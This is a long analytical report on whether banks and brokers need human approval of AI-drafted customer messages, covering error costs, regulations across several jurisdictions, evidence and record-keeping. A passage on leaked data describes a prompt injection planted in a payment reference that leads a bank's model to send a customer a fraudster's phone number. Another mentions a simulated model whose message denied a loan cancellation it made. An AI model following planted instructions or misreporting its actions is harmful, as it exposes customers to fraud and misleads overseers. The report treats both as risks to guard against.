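A false promise to open a dispute can do lasting damage because a customer who believes the bank has opened one may not dispute the charge in writing before the deadline. US cardholders have 60 days after a charge appears on their statement to do so (Money Talks News, *Trump’s CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*).

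The CFPB's chatbot report imposed no obligations. The bureau said so in a note, adding that firms could still be liable if their chatbots failed to comply with existing law. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The chatbot report was not one of them, and it was still on the bureau's website in July 2026. The withdrawn documents did include the data-security circular that the report cites and a 2013 bulletin on unfair and deceptive debt collection. The laws these documents interpreted remain in force.

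CFPB enforcement has become less likely, though. In the same notice, the bureau said it would limit its enforcement to what the law requires of it. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions, according to Money Talks News. The Federal Trade Commission and the states can also enforce bans on unfair and deceptive practices, but their powers don't cover every bank. State authorities have become more active and have hired some of the bureau's former staff.

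### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety

Even if a bank has never heard of a competitor's model seriously harming a customer, it may have happened. Before the public can learn of a case, the customer has to discover that the answer was wrong, realise that software wrote it, and complain. If only one customer in five got past each of these steps, fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred would lead to a complaint about AI, and the competitor might settle that complaint privately.

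Draft-only mode makes the second step harder. When an employee approves and signs a generated letter, the customer cannot tell that a model wrote the mistake.

US complaint data don't fill this gap. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed abuse by credit-repair firms and social media influencers. A few thousand more complaints about false AI answers would hardly be visible in that total.

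Until recently, researchers could look for these cases by reading customers' accounts in their complaints. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing these accounts because it was concerned that they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). That concern is reasonable, but without the accounts, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a complaint about a wrong fee began with a chatbot, a letter or an employee.

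The clearest evidence of errors in live services comes from firms that looked for them. Ryt Bank's developers and T-Tech both published error rates for their assistants, as described earlier, but neither reported what harm the errors caused customers.

### Leaked data and planted instructions

The bank can't undo a disclosure the way it can correct a wrong date. If it sends a customer's balance to her estranged husband, he will still know it after the bank apologises. EU law generally requires the bank to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of such a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

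Attackers can also steal what customers write to a chatbot. In 2018 hackers broke into the servers of the company that supplied a chatbot for Ticketmaster UK's payments page and added code that recorded what customers entered. According to the CFPB, the attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 payment cards. Reviewing the chatbot's replies would not have revealed the attack, because nothing was wrong with the replies.

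The CFPB considers chat logs sensitive. A bank in draft-only mode has even more to protect, because it stores each draft with the customer's question and the account data used to write it.

An outsider can also use prompt injection to insert fraudulent instructions into the bank's own messages. A fraudster might send a customer one cent with an instruction to the model in the payment reference. When she asks the bank what the payment is, the model follows the instruction and generates a reply directing her to call the fraudster's number to confirm her details. Because the reply comes from the bank, checking the sender's address won't protect her.

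An attentive reviewer might notice the unfamiliar number. Code that allows only phone numbers and links from an approved list would catch it more reliably, but would miss a planted sentence that only told the customer to ignore the bank's next fraud warning. The fraudster is mainly to blame for her loss, but she could still argue that the bank was careless to give a stranger's text to a model that writes to customers.

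### The argument that most errors are cheap

Supporters of direct answers can reply that most mistakes do far less damage. If a wrong balance leads to an overdraft charge, the bank refunds the charge. US law also gives customers some protection. A card issuer must remove a charge that a customer successfully disputes, and someone who reports a lost debit card within two business days can lose at most $50, according to Money Talks News. These rights cover payments rather than bad answers, but they limit the cost of some bad answers about payments.

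Reviewing drafts also costs money, so the bank can calculate how costly an error must be before a check is worthwhile:

break-even cost of an error = cost of one check ÷ (draft error rate × share caught)

At €40 an hour, a one-minute check costs €0.67. If 2 percent of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 30 percent of these, checking saves money only if the average wrong message costs more than about €110. Even the false "yes" about withdrawal cost less than that, at €77 per recipient. Its 5,000 recipients lost an average of €29 each, because only one in ten acted on it, and the investigation cost another €48 per recipient.

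But drafts about withdrawal are wrong much more often than average. The models in Huyut's simulation failed in about a third of withdrawal cases. If 30 percent of the bank's drafts about withdrawal are wrong, the break-even cost falls to about €7, and the bank should check them all until code calculates the date. A fairly cheap error can justify human approval if the model makes it often enough.

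This calculation treats the customer's loss as if the bank had to pay it. A bank that counts only the compensation it expects to pay will find far fewer checks worthwhile, especially if most customers never discover the mistake.

A bank also has to find errors quickly to keep their cost low, which did not happen in the loan customer's case. A bank that stops reviewing messages because it can reverse its mistakes needs monitoring that finds them within days.

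### Measuring what errors cost

A bank could replace these invented figures with real ones by following up on the wrong messages that specialists find in a random sample. It would correct each message immediately, then record what the customer had already done because of the error, how much she lost, how long the error went unnoticed, and the staff time and compensation needed to put things right. The bank should ask the same questions of similar customers who received correct answers, because people also take out expensive loans for reasons unrelated to its messages.

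The average cost in such a sample could be misleading. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 wrong messages cost €20 and the remaining one costs €50,000. The true average is about €70, but a sample of 500 wrong messages has about a 60 percent chance of including no €50,000 message, in which case the bank would conclude that an error costs €20. A single bank might need years to learn what its worst messages cost. Regulators could find out much sooner if every bank reported the number of customers affected, the days until discovery and the total loss after each incident.

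## Whether the law requires a person to approve

Regulators have written rules on AI without waiting for such figures. Most of these rules require something other than an employee's approval of everything a firm's model writes. But many mention human oversight or intervention, which a firm could easily mistake for a requirement to approve every message.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A rule about AI and customers can impose any of four duties:

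- Approval before sending: an authorised person reads each message and decides whether the customer gets it.
- Supervision: the firm tests the system, monitors it and can stop it, but nobody has to read a particular message beforehand.
- Access to a person: a customer who asks to deal with an employee can do so.
- Disclosure: the firm tells customers that they are dealing with software, or that software wrote the text.

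Only approval requires an employee to review the model's wrong "yes" before it reaches the loan customer. Good supervision might have revealed the counting error in a test before she wrote. Access to a person helps her only if she doubts the answer enough to ask for one. Disclosure may make her doubt it, though a notice that AI can be wrong doesn't identify which sentence to check. A bank could follow every rule on access and disclosure and still send her the wrong answer.

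Draft-only mode doesn't satisfy the other duties either. If a customer asks for a person and gets another generated reply that an employee has approved, she could reasonably object that she still hasn't reached a person.

The rules also differ in force. A firm that breaks a binding rule can face a penalty. A supervisory expectation is weaker, because a firm can depart from what the regulator wants to see if it persuades its supervisor that its own method is good enough. Where there is neither a rule nor an expectation, a firm that uses draft-only mode does so by choice. In the US, FINRA's Rule 2210 makes approval mandatory for most of brokers' retail communications, while the OCC's framework for examining national banks deals with supervision and creates no obligations.

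### Hong Kong's securities regulator

Hong Kong's regulators have come closer than most to expecting firms to use draft-only mode. On 12 November 2024, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses brokers, asset managers and other securities businesses, issued a circular on generative language models, effective immediately.

The SFC generally considers it high-risk to use a model to give investors or clients investment recommendations, advice or research, according to Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024). In these uses, the firm should have a person review the output for factual accuracy before passing it to the user. The law firm Freshfields likewise understands the SFC to want a person to review all of the model's output before anyone acts on it, which for client messages means draft-only mode.

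For other client uses, such as a chatbot that explains how to change an address, the SFC asks for disclosure and supervision. The firm has to state prominently that the user is interacting with AI and that the output may be inaccurate, and in high-risk uses it has to repeat this at every interaction. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) notes that the SFC had observed firms answering client enquiries through chatbots, so the SFC presumably meant to exempt ordinary chatbot replies from the review requirement.

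A single conversation can include both replies that need a person's approval and replies that don't. For example, a client might ask her broker's chatbot what her fund returned last year, then ask whether she should keep it. The first answer is a fact and the second is investment advice, so the software has to detect the change and hold the second answer for a person to review. If the model adds to its first answer that the fund is "a good one to hold", that reply probably needs review too.

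The review is also meant only to catch hallucinations. A reviewer who checks just the facts might approve an email whose statements about a fund are all true, even though the fund is far too risky for the client. Preventing that depends on the rules about suitable advice, which apply no matter who or what writes the email.

The SFC doesn't treat human review as sufficient. Debevoise reports that firms must also check whether rewording a prompt changes the answer, and keep testing and monitoring the model even when a person reviews its output. This is a sensible precaution, since the doctors in Biro's simulation missed most of the errors in their drafts. Firms remain accountable for the output whatever safeguards they use. Firms planning a high-risk use should follow the SFC's rules on notifying it of significant changes to their business, and the SFC encourages them to discuss their plans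 with it early.

Debevoise describes the circular as setting requirements, whereas Clifford Chance says it is meant to guide firms in meeting obligations they already have. If Clifford Chance is right, a broker that sent unreviewed investment advice would not break a separate rule on approval. But it would have trouble showing that it had met its general obligations after ignoring its regulator's guidance on how to meet them.

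### Hong Kong's banking regulator

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, asks for human review at a particular stage of deployment rather than for particular types of message. In its circular of 19 August 2024, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the HKMA says banks should adopt a human-in-the-loop approach "during the early stage" of deploying generative AI for customers, so that a human keeps control and ensures the model's output is accurate and not misleading.

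The HKMA doesn't define the early stage by a number of months or an error rate. The phrase could refer to the whole industry's use of the technology, since the HKMA says elsewhere in the circular that banks' adoption is still at an early stage. It more naturally refers to the period after each bank launches its own application, because the HKMA treats human review as part of validating the model. On that reading, a bank that introduces its first chatbot in 2027 should start with human review, even if its competitors have already stopped using it.

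The wording also leaves some doubt about what the human has to do. Keeping control of "the decision-making process" is a looser requirement than approving each message, so a bank might argue that reading a large sample every day is enough. That argument would be weak in the first weeks, because checking a sample can't ensure that the other messages are accurate. A bank would be safer starting in draft-only mode and telling the HKMA what evidence it will use to decide when to relax that restriction.

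A reviewer would also have to look for more than false statements, because the HKMA's definition of hallucination includes output that is incomplete, lacks important information or is irrelevant to the context. Under that definition, a reply that explains how to withdraw from a loan but omits the duty to repay it is a hallucination.

During the early stage, the bank should also let customers opt out of generative AI and ask a human to intervene in its decisions, as far as practicable. If it can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to have those decisions reviewed. Under the circular, banks should also tell customers that they use generative AI, what they use it for and what its limitations are. This duty has no time limit. The HKMA therefore expects banks to meet all four duties at first, but a bank whose application has matured could stop approving messages while still meeting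 the others.

### A right to human intervention in the EU

EU Directive 2023/2673 gives customers a right to reach a person if they buy financial services at a distance, for example online. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023).

Article 16d(3) of the text published by the Council of the EU applies to traders that use online tools. Before entering a contract, the consumer has a right "to request and to obtain human intervention", in the same language as the information she received about the contract. Afterwards, she has this right only "in justified cases". In a summary, the European Parliament gives robo-advice and chatbots as examples of online tools, and explains that the right is meant to help consumers understand how the contract would affect their finances.

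Ireland's national regulations introduce a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot, according to *New rights for financial services consumers introduced*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. For example, a bank's chatbot could explain savings account terms to a customer without any employee reading the replies, but the bank would have to provide a person if she asked for one. The right implies that chatbots may answer customers, so it hardly supports the view that a person has to approve every reply.

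The loan customer may not have the right to human intervention. She has already signed, so she would need to show that hers is a justified case, a term the article doesn't define. A person about to lose a contractual right seems to have a good claim. But under Article 16d(5), if another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules on adequate explanations, only those rules apply. EU consumer credit law has such rules, so a bank could argue that this directive's right to human intervention doesn't cover her loan.

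Under Article 16d, the trader also bears the burden of proving that it gave adequate explanations. A bank that explains its products through a chatbot therefore needs to keep the conversations and should record when customers asked for a person and when they got one.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its main duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In retail finance these are mainly systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A model that answers customers' questions or drafts letters to them is not high-risk merely because a bank or insurer uses it. If one system decides to refuse a loan and another writes the letter, the duties for high-risk systems apply to the one that decides.

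Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this amounts to a general duty to approve each output. Article 14 creates such a duty only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar clause for credit scoring or insurance, which is good evidence that it doesn't require approval there.

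These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The disclosure duty in Article 50 is more relevant to customer messages because it doesn't depend on a high-risk classification. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its developer must design it to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule covers a bank's chatbot. It probably doesn't cover an email that an employee has read, approved and sent in her own name, since the customer is corresponding with the employee. If the bank switched from draft-only mode to direct answers, customers would be told that AI wrote the answer, but no employee would check it first.

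### What European banking officials expect

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks operating in the EU, has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI. Two EBA officials gave their views in May 2026 interviews with Bloomberg, which The Business Times published as *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*.

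Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said that humans should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. She thought they should do so at many points in a chain of AI processes, not just at the end. She thought more complex models needed more human control, so that the bank could explain the models' results to customers and regulators.

Merkeviciute's point about chains applies to draft-only mode, where a person approves the message only at the end of the chain. A reviewer may approve a well-written letter refusing credit without knowing that an error in the income figure led to the refusal. Her approach would also have a person check that figure when it enters the assessment, which is a better place to catch the error.

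Alain Otaegui, a digital finance expert at the EBA, accepted a high degree of automation in fraud detection and in checking customers' identities. But he said banks "need to retain at least some minimum level of human on the loop", which means human supervision rather than approval.

Neither official was discussing replies to customers, and remarks in an interview aren't binding. Still, the remarks suggest that if a bank automates its correspondence, national supervisors may be more likely to ask who monitors the system and who can explain its answers than to order the bank to have someone read every reply.

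### The UK

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies mainly on rules that don't mention AI. The most important is the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must communicate in a way customers can understand, test communications beforehand where appropriate, and monitor whether those communications work. They must also support customers properly after the sale, including those in vulnerable circumstances.

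A bank could meet the testing requirement without holding each reply for approval, by testing its replies about withdrawal on a group of customers before launch and then watching for complaints and misunderstandings. But the Duty concerns outcomes, so one good test would do little to protect a bank whose system gave 5,000 customers the wrong answer. The rules on support may also lead a bank to have staff help some customers directly, such as someone recently bereaved who can't manage a chatbot.

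In UK law on financial promotions, "approval" means approval by an authorised firm, not sign-off by an individual. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business may generally communicate an invitation to invest only if it is an authorised firm or an authorised firm has approved the content. Approval is therefore for businesses that lack authorisation. An authorised bank may send its customers an advertisement for its own fund under this section without another firm's approval. The advertisement must still be fair, clear and not misleading, and the bank decides how its staff or software check it.

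For an unauthorised company, the same section makes it hard to send generated promotions without review. Suppose a start-up uses a model to write a different invitation to each potential investor. The authorised firm approving the promotions must first confirm that they follow the FCA's rules, which it can't do for wording the model hasn't written yet. Unless an exemption applies, the start-up would have to submit every version or use fixed wording.

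In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI and would rely on existing frameworks such as the Consumer Duty. Under that approach, a UK bank needs good reasons for whichever mode it chooses, but the FCA has not required draft-only mode.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Its press release, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), lists human oversight as one of several controls that firms should apply in proportion to the risk, alongside others such as testing, monitoring and data management. Firms would assess that risk by the AI's possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

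MAS published the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The earlier date applies to governance and risk management systems, and the later one to controls over the life of an AI system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Human oversight is one of the later controls, so the new guidelines do not oblige a Singaporean bank to use draft-only mode in 2026.

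The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that MAS also says basic policies (such as a ban on entering confidential or client information) are enough where poor performance by the AI is unlikely to have a material adverse impact on the firm, its customers or others. MAS's examples of such uses include drafting and proofreading emails and designing marketing materials.

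A bank shouldn't take this as permission to let a model send emails. Drafting an email is low-risk partly because someone normally reads it before sending it. The example of a basic policy also suggests only limited drafting, because a model that isn't allowed access to client information can't state when the loan customer's withdrawal period ends. If a bank gives the model her records and lets it reply to her directly, MAS would expect the risk assessment to reflect both the consequences of an error and the system's autonomy. MAS names credit decisions and insurance underwriting as activities that need stricter controls. The risk of a letter that merely reports such a decision falls between that of those activities and that of drafting an email.

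Draft-only mode could lower a system's risk rating in Singapore, as it could under the OCC's tiers.

The Business Times reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance. Fintech News Singapore describes a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what the firm records about consequential decisions. For now, the framework is a possible approach and imposes no obligations. It could later affect customer messages, because sending an email is one of the actions an agent can take.

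### Vietnam's draft rules on disclosure

Vietnam's draft rules on AI in banking would require disclosure but not prior approval. The State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, released the draft circular in early 2026. It covers banks and payment providers such as e-wallet companies. According to Viet Nam News, a bank would have to tell customers before it used virtual assistants, automated hotlines or chatbots to communicate with them. It would also have to disclose AI-generated content clearly and tell customers if it used AI to recognise their emotions.

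The draft would let customers complain about decisions based on AI and require the bank to assign an employee to review each complaint. This right to reach a person applies after a decision, and it wouldn't have helped the loan customer before she acted on the wrong answer, because she had no reason to complain yet.

One proposed rule would prohibit banks from using AI to exploit a customer's age, disability or financial hardship to market risky or unsuitable products. The reported draft doesn't prescribe how to comply, so a bank could have people approve marketing aimed at elderly customers, keep the model from seeing customers' ages, or block such campaigns in software.

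The central bank expected the rules to take effect in March 2026 and planned to give existing systems until September 2027 to comply. These terms and dates come from the draft and may change, so a bank in Vietnam should check the final circular before relying on them.

### Requirement, expectation or choice

The table shows how each set of rules applies to a firm that wants its model to write to customers. "Choice" means the firm may decide whether a person approves each message, but it is still responsible for errors in the messages it sends.

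| Rules | Duties besides approval | Approval before sending |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2210, US brokers | Supervision | Legal requirement for most retail communications |
| SFC circular: investment advice, recommendations and research | Supervision and disclosure | Supervisory expectation |
| SFC circular: other uses with clients | Supervision and disclosure | Choice |
| HKMA circular | Supervision, access to a person and disclosure | Supervisory expectation in the early stage, then choice |
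| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Access to a person | Choice |
| EU AI Act | Supervision of high-risk systems, disclosure by chatbots | Choice |
| UK Consumer Duty | Supervision and suitable support | Choice |
| UK promotions by unauthorised companies | Content rules | Legal requirement, met by an authorised firm |
| MAS guidelines | Supervision | Choice |
| Vietnam's draft circular | Disclosure, staff review of complaints about AI decisions | Choice |

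Every approval duty in the table mainly concerns investments, except the HKMA's early-stage expectation. This probably reflects the long history of approval at brokerage firms more than a comparison of harms.

A bank that reviewed only what these rules require could therefore have two people discuss the wording of a fund advertisement while its system sent thousands of borrowers the wrong deadline. None of these lists includes messages that refuse a complaint or answer a question about withdrawal. Whether a person should approve such messages depends almost entirely on the bank's own evidence.

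A group that operates in several countries would do better to have its software select the rule for each message than to apply the strictest rule everywhere. The software would use the customer's country, the company sending the message and the content of the draft, and would hold the draft for a person whenever it couldn't determine which rule applies. The strictest rule would be little burden for mass promotions, but applying it to every reply would make customers in Dublin wait for an employee because a regulator in Hong Kong expects one to be involved during a launch.

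## What a firm must show to keep or lift the restriction

Where the law lets a bank choose whether to require human approval, the bank still has to justify its choice to its regulator and its own staff. Examiners ask whether the control works and whether they can inspect it, and the staff who run the process ask whether it is worth the delay and workload.

Evidence that satisfies an examiner may be useless to a manager, and vice versa. An examiner can easily inspect a log with a name and a time beside every message, but a manager can't use it to judge whether her 24 reviewers prevent enough harm to justify their salaries. A survey in which customers praise fast replies may persuade the manager, but it gives the examiner no reason to believe that the replies were correct. A bank needs good evidence to keep draft-only mode as much as to lift it, because human approval costs money and makes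 customers wait even if it catches almost no errors.

### The evidence file

For the regulator, the bank can collect its evidence in one file, organised by kind of message.

| Evidence | What the file should contain |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | What the model may draft, what it may send, and which data and systems it can reach |
| Test results | Error rates for each kind of message, with a description of the worst failures |
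| Detection rates | The share of planted errors that reviewers caught, for each kind of error |
| Edits and rejections | How often reviewers changed or rejected drafts, why, and how long they took |
| Incidents | Each serious error that reached customers, how many it affected, how long it went unnoticed and what the bank did |
| Responsibility | The manager who answers for the system and the reviewer who approved each message |

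Steptoe recommends similar materials to banks preparing for an OCC examination, although the OCC doesn't require a bank to assemble them.

A firm has to define the assistant's permitted uses precisely enough for an examiner to check them against the logs. An examiner can check a rule such as "the assistant may state the last day of the withdrawal period, but must pass every request to withdraw to an employee", but "the assistant helps customers with loans" is too vague. According to Crowell & Moring, under the OCC's framework, activity outside a system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Correct tax advice from a chatbot that isn't approved to give it could therefore still count against the bank.

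An empty incident record means little unless the file also shows how the bank looked for incidents. Naming a manager helps only if that person can change or stop the system. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) reports that the US bank BNY has 134 "digital employees" with their own logins, each with a human manager responsible for its training and quality control. An examiner might ask one of these managers when she last restricted what her digital employee could do.

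### Why a high approval rate proves little

A high approval rate can mean either that the drafts are good or that the review is careless. Suppose the reviewers at each of two banks read 10,000 drafts a day, approve 99 percent unchanged, and correct errors in the other 100. If 120 of the first bank's drafts were wrong, 20 wrong messages go out. If 1,000 of the second bank's were wrong, 900 go out.

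A firm can plant errors in drafts to measure how many its reviewers catch. The first bank's reviewers would catch about 83 in 100, and the second bank's about 10. Approval times also help. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs almost 50 seconds for a 200-word letter, so a reviewer who usually approves such letters after four seconds isn't reading them. A longer time proves less, because the reviewer may have just left the screen open.

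The OCC's framework also warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", as quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, notes that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight if they leave reviewers too little time. A bank that offers its approval rate as proof of good drafts should expect an examiner to ask for the detection rate as well.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

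A model's supplier may offer the bank a benchmark score instead of test results. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that no financial institution should approve a system on such a score alone. They work for the Italian firm Prometeia and draw on their experience validating AI systems for financial institutions. Even a strong model can send a wrong answer if retrieval, an automatic check or a transfer to staff fails.

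In their paper, published in July, they propose examining five areas:

- the data, including the documents from which the system retrieves its answers
- the design, and whether it suits the task
- performance
- use and governance
- the IT, including how the system copes with heavy demand or a supplier's failure

The findings go into an evidence package with measurements, expert judgements, known failures, repairs and the controls that will apply after release. The package should support a decision to approve the system, approve it with conditions or reject it. A bank could use conditional approval to let a model draft complaint replies but not send them.

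To show how well the AI performs, the bank would first define what counts as correct, incomplete or unsafe for each use. It would then report results by category and describe the worst failures, since an average can hide a rare but severe failure.

Payzun and colleagues also distinguish tests by how much the tester sees. A black-box test covers only the question and the final answer. A grey-box test adds some internal information, such as the retrieved passages, and a white-box test covers every tool call. In Huyut's simulated bank, a white-box test would reveal a loan cancellation that a black-box test would miss because the final message denies it.

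To find the cause of an error, a tester can rerun the case with one component changed. For example, if the model still answers a loan question incorrectly when given the right section of the manual, better search won't fix the error.

Language models can help grade the answers, but Payzun and colleagues warn that these models tend to favour long answers and answers from related models. Several models can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a blind spot. The bank should therefore compare the models' grades with experts' grades and have experts examine disagreements.

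Their argument is convincing, and the studies of simulated banks support it. But the paper contains no experiments of its own, and it gives neither an acceptable error rate nor the number of cases to test. The researchers do this kind of validation themselves, so they stand to benefit if banks want more of it.

### What US brokers must keep

US record-keeping rules already require brokers to keep part of this evidence. According to Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses*, SEC Rule 17a-4 covers communications a broker receives and copies of those it sends, "and any approvals thereof", if they relate to its "business as such". This includes internal memoranda and communications. Brokers must keep these records for three years, and investment advisers must keep theirs for five, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn.

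Applied to a generated reply about a customer's investments, the rule gives clear answers for some items and not for others.

| Item | Must a US broker keep it? |
|---|---|
| The customer's question | Yes |
| The message she received | Yes |
| A principal's approval of that message | Yes |
| A reviewer's email to a colleague about the draft | Yes, as an internal communication |
| The prompt that produced the draft | Disputed |
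| A draft that nobody sent | Unsettled |

The rule requires brokers to keep approvals but doesn't mention rejections. Brokers therefore may not have to keep the drafts that reviewers rejected or rewrote, even though these are among the best evidence that review works.

Saurack reported in July that neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided whether a prompt or its output is a record. Diamond and Sheridan give arguments for both views. A prompt could be a command to software, much like an internet search, which firms have not treated as a record. But FINRA already treats a chatbot's messages to investors as communications, and a saved prompt can show an examiner how the firm arrived at a text. A prompt to an outside supplier may also be an indirect communication with its staff, though this argument does not apply if the broker runs the model itself.

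Another argument against keeping prompts is that many don't concern the broker's "business as such". That may work for a prompt about a compliance manual, but it is weak for one that produces a reply about a customer's fund, because answering the customer is the broker's business. In February 2026, Arete Wealth Management unsuccessfully made a similar argument in a US federal court about text messages it hadn't kept.

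FINRA's 2026 oversight report also leaves unclear whether firms must keep prompts and drafts. According to the vendor blog Archive Intel, the belief that the report extended record-keeping to them comes from one sentence about practices that a firm "may want to consider". But firms must review and retain chatbot replies that reach customers in the way their audience and distribution require, as Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*.

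The securities industry wants to keep fewer records. SIFMA (2025), the trade association for US securities firms, asked the SEC to exclude AI-generated meeting transcripts from recordkeeping rules, arguing that they are "not communications at all". It also requested a safe harbor, which would protect a firm with reasonable procedures from liability for failing to keep a few records. In May, SIFMA (2026) added that the recordkeeping burden was growing as firms used more AI.

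In *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), the Investment Adviser Association and Investment Company Institute make a similar case about the rule for advisers. They argue that preliminary or duplicate internal messages do little to help examiners and that every extra record adds to the risk from hackers. The concern about hackers is reasonable for rejected drafts, since a reviewer may have rejected one because it contained another customer's data. Corso's *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (30 November 2026) reported that the SEC could soon propose lighter recordkeeping duties for advisers, who follow a different rule from brokers.

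Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC's present leadership is unlikely to seek large penalties from firms that don't keep prompts, but warn that a later administration might. A broker that deletes its prompts today could have to explain the deletion to different officials in 2029. The SEC has brought 95 cases over missing records and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, according to the Investment Adviser Association and Investment Company Institute.

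Keeping prompts and unsent drafts for three years is the sensible choice for a broker in draft-only mode, and Saurack reports that firms are moving in that direction. The broker can limit the privacy risk by restricting access and, as Payzun and colleagues suggest, by logging prompt identifiers and references to retrieved documents instead of the full text.

Rule 17a-4 doesn't cover a bank's letters about consumer loans. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the OCC's framework for national banks mentions keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions but doesn't require it.

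### When review pays for itself

Managers can compare the cost of review with the harm it prevents, using the same reasoning as the earlier estimate of how costly an error must be. Review pays when

draft error rate × share caught × loss per wrong message > cost of one review

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of drafts are wrong, reviewers catch 60 percent of these, and each review costs $1.50 (two minutes of an employee's time at $45 an hour). Of every 1,000 reviews, 12 stop a wrong message, so review pays if the average wrong message costs more than $1.50 ÷ 0.012 = $125. A bank with 10,000 drafts a day would spend $15,000 a day to stop 120 errors.

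The break-even loss rises quickly if drafts improve or reviewers pay less attention.

| Draft error rate | Share caught | Break-even loss per wrong message |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | $125 |
| 2% | 30% | $250 |
| 0.2% | 60% | $1,250 |
| 0.2% | 10% | $7,500 |

The cost of review should also include delay. If review makes one reply in 500 arrive too late, and each late reply costs the customer $100, delay adds an average of $0.20 to the cost of each review and raises the first figure in the table to about $142.

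The average loss can mislead managers when a few errors are severe. Suppose that of 1,000 wrong messages at an insurer, 995 cost customers $10 each and five cost $20,000 each. The average is about $110, below the break-even loss of $125, so an insurer relying on it would stop reviewing messages. But suppose all five severe errors are in letters refusing claims, which account for only 20 of the 1,000 wrong messages. A wrong refusal letter costs about $5,000 on average. Reviewing one refusal letter prevents about $60 of harm for $1.50, while reviewing any other message prevents about 12 cents of harm. The insurer should review the refusals and send the rest without review.

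The formula also assumes reviewers catch severe errors as often as minor ones. If they caught 60 percent of the $10 errors but only 10 percent of the $20,000 ones, their overall detection rate would still be about 60 percent, but they would prevent only a quarter as much harm as the formula predicts. This could easily happen, since most of the doctors in Biro's simulation missed even life-threatening errors. Planted errors should therefore include severe ones, and the file should report their detection rate separately.

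Adding up losses also treats 2,000 customers who lose $10 each as equal to one family that loses $20,000. A firm that considers the family's loss worse can set a limit on how much one customer could lose, and require approval for any kind of message whose worst plausible error would exceed it, whatever the average loss.

### How many correct messages are enough

Before it lifts the restriction for one kind of message, a bank might want to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those messages are wrong. It could have specialists check a random sample of about 3,000. If they find no errors, the bank can claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system with a rate that high or higher would have at most about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing the test.

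If the specialists do find errors, the bank needs a larger sample to make the same claim.

| Errors found | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The bank has to fix the sample size beforehand. If it tested an unchanged system three times on 3,000 messages and reported only a clean result, a system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 14 percent chance of passing. An adequate system can also fail. One that makes one error in 2,000 messages, half the target rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 without an error.

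The specialists have to check each message as it would go out without review, after the automatic checks but before any employee edits it. They will miss some errors. If they notice only 60 percent, finding no errors in a sample of 3,000 messages supports a claim that at most about 1 in 600 contains an error. To claim at most 1 in 1,000, the bank would need to find none in 5,000.

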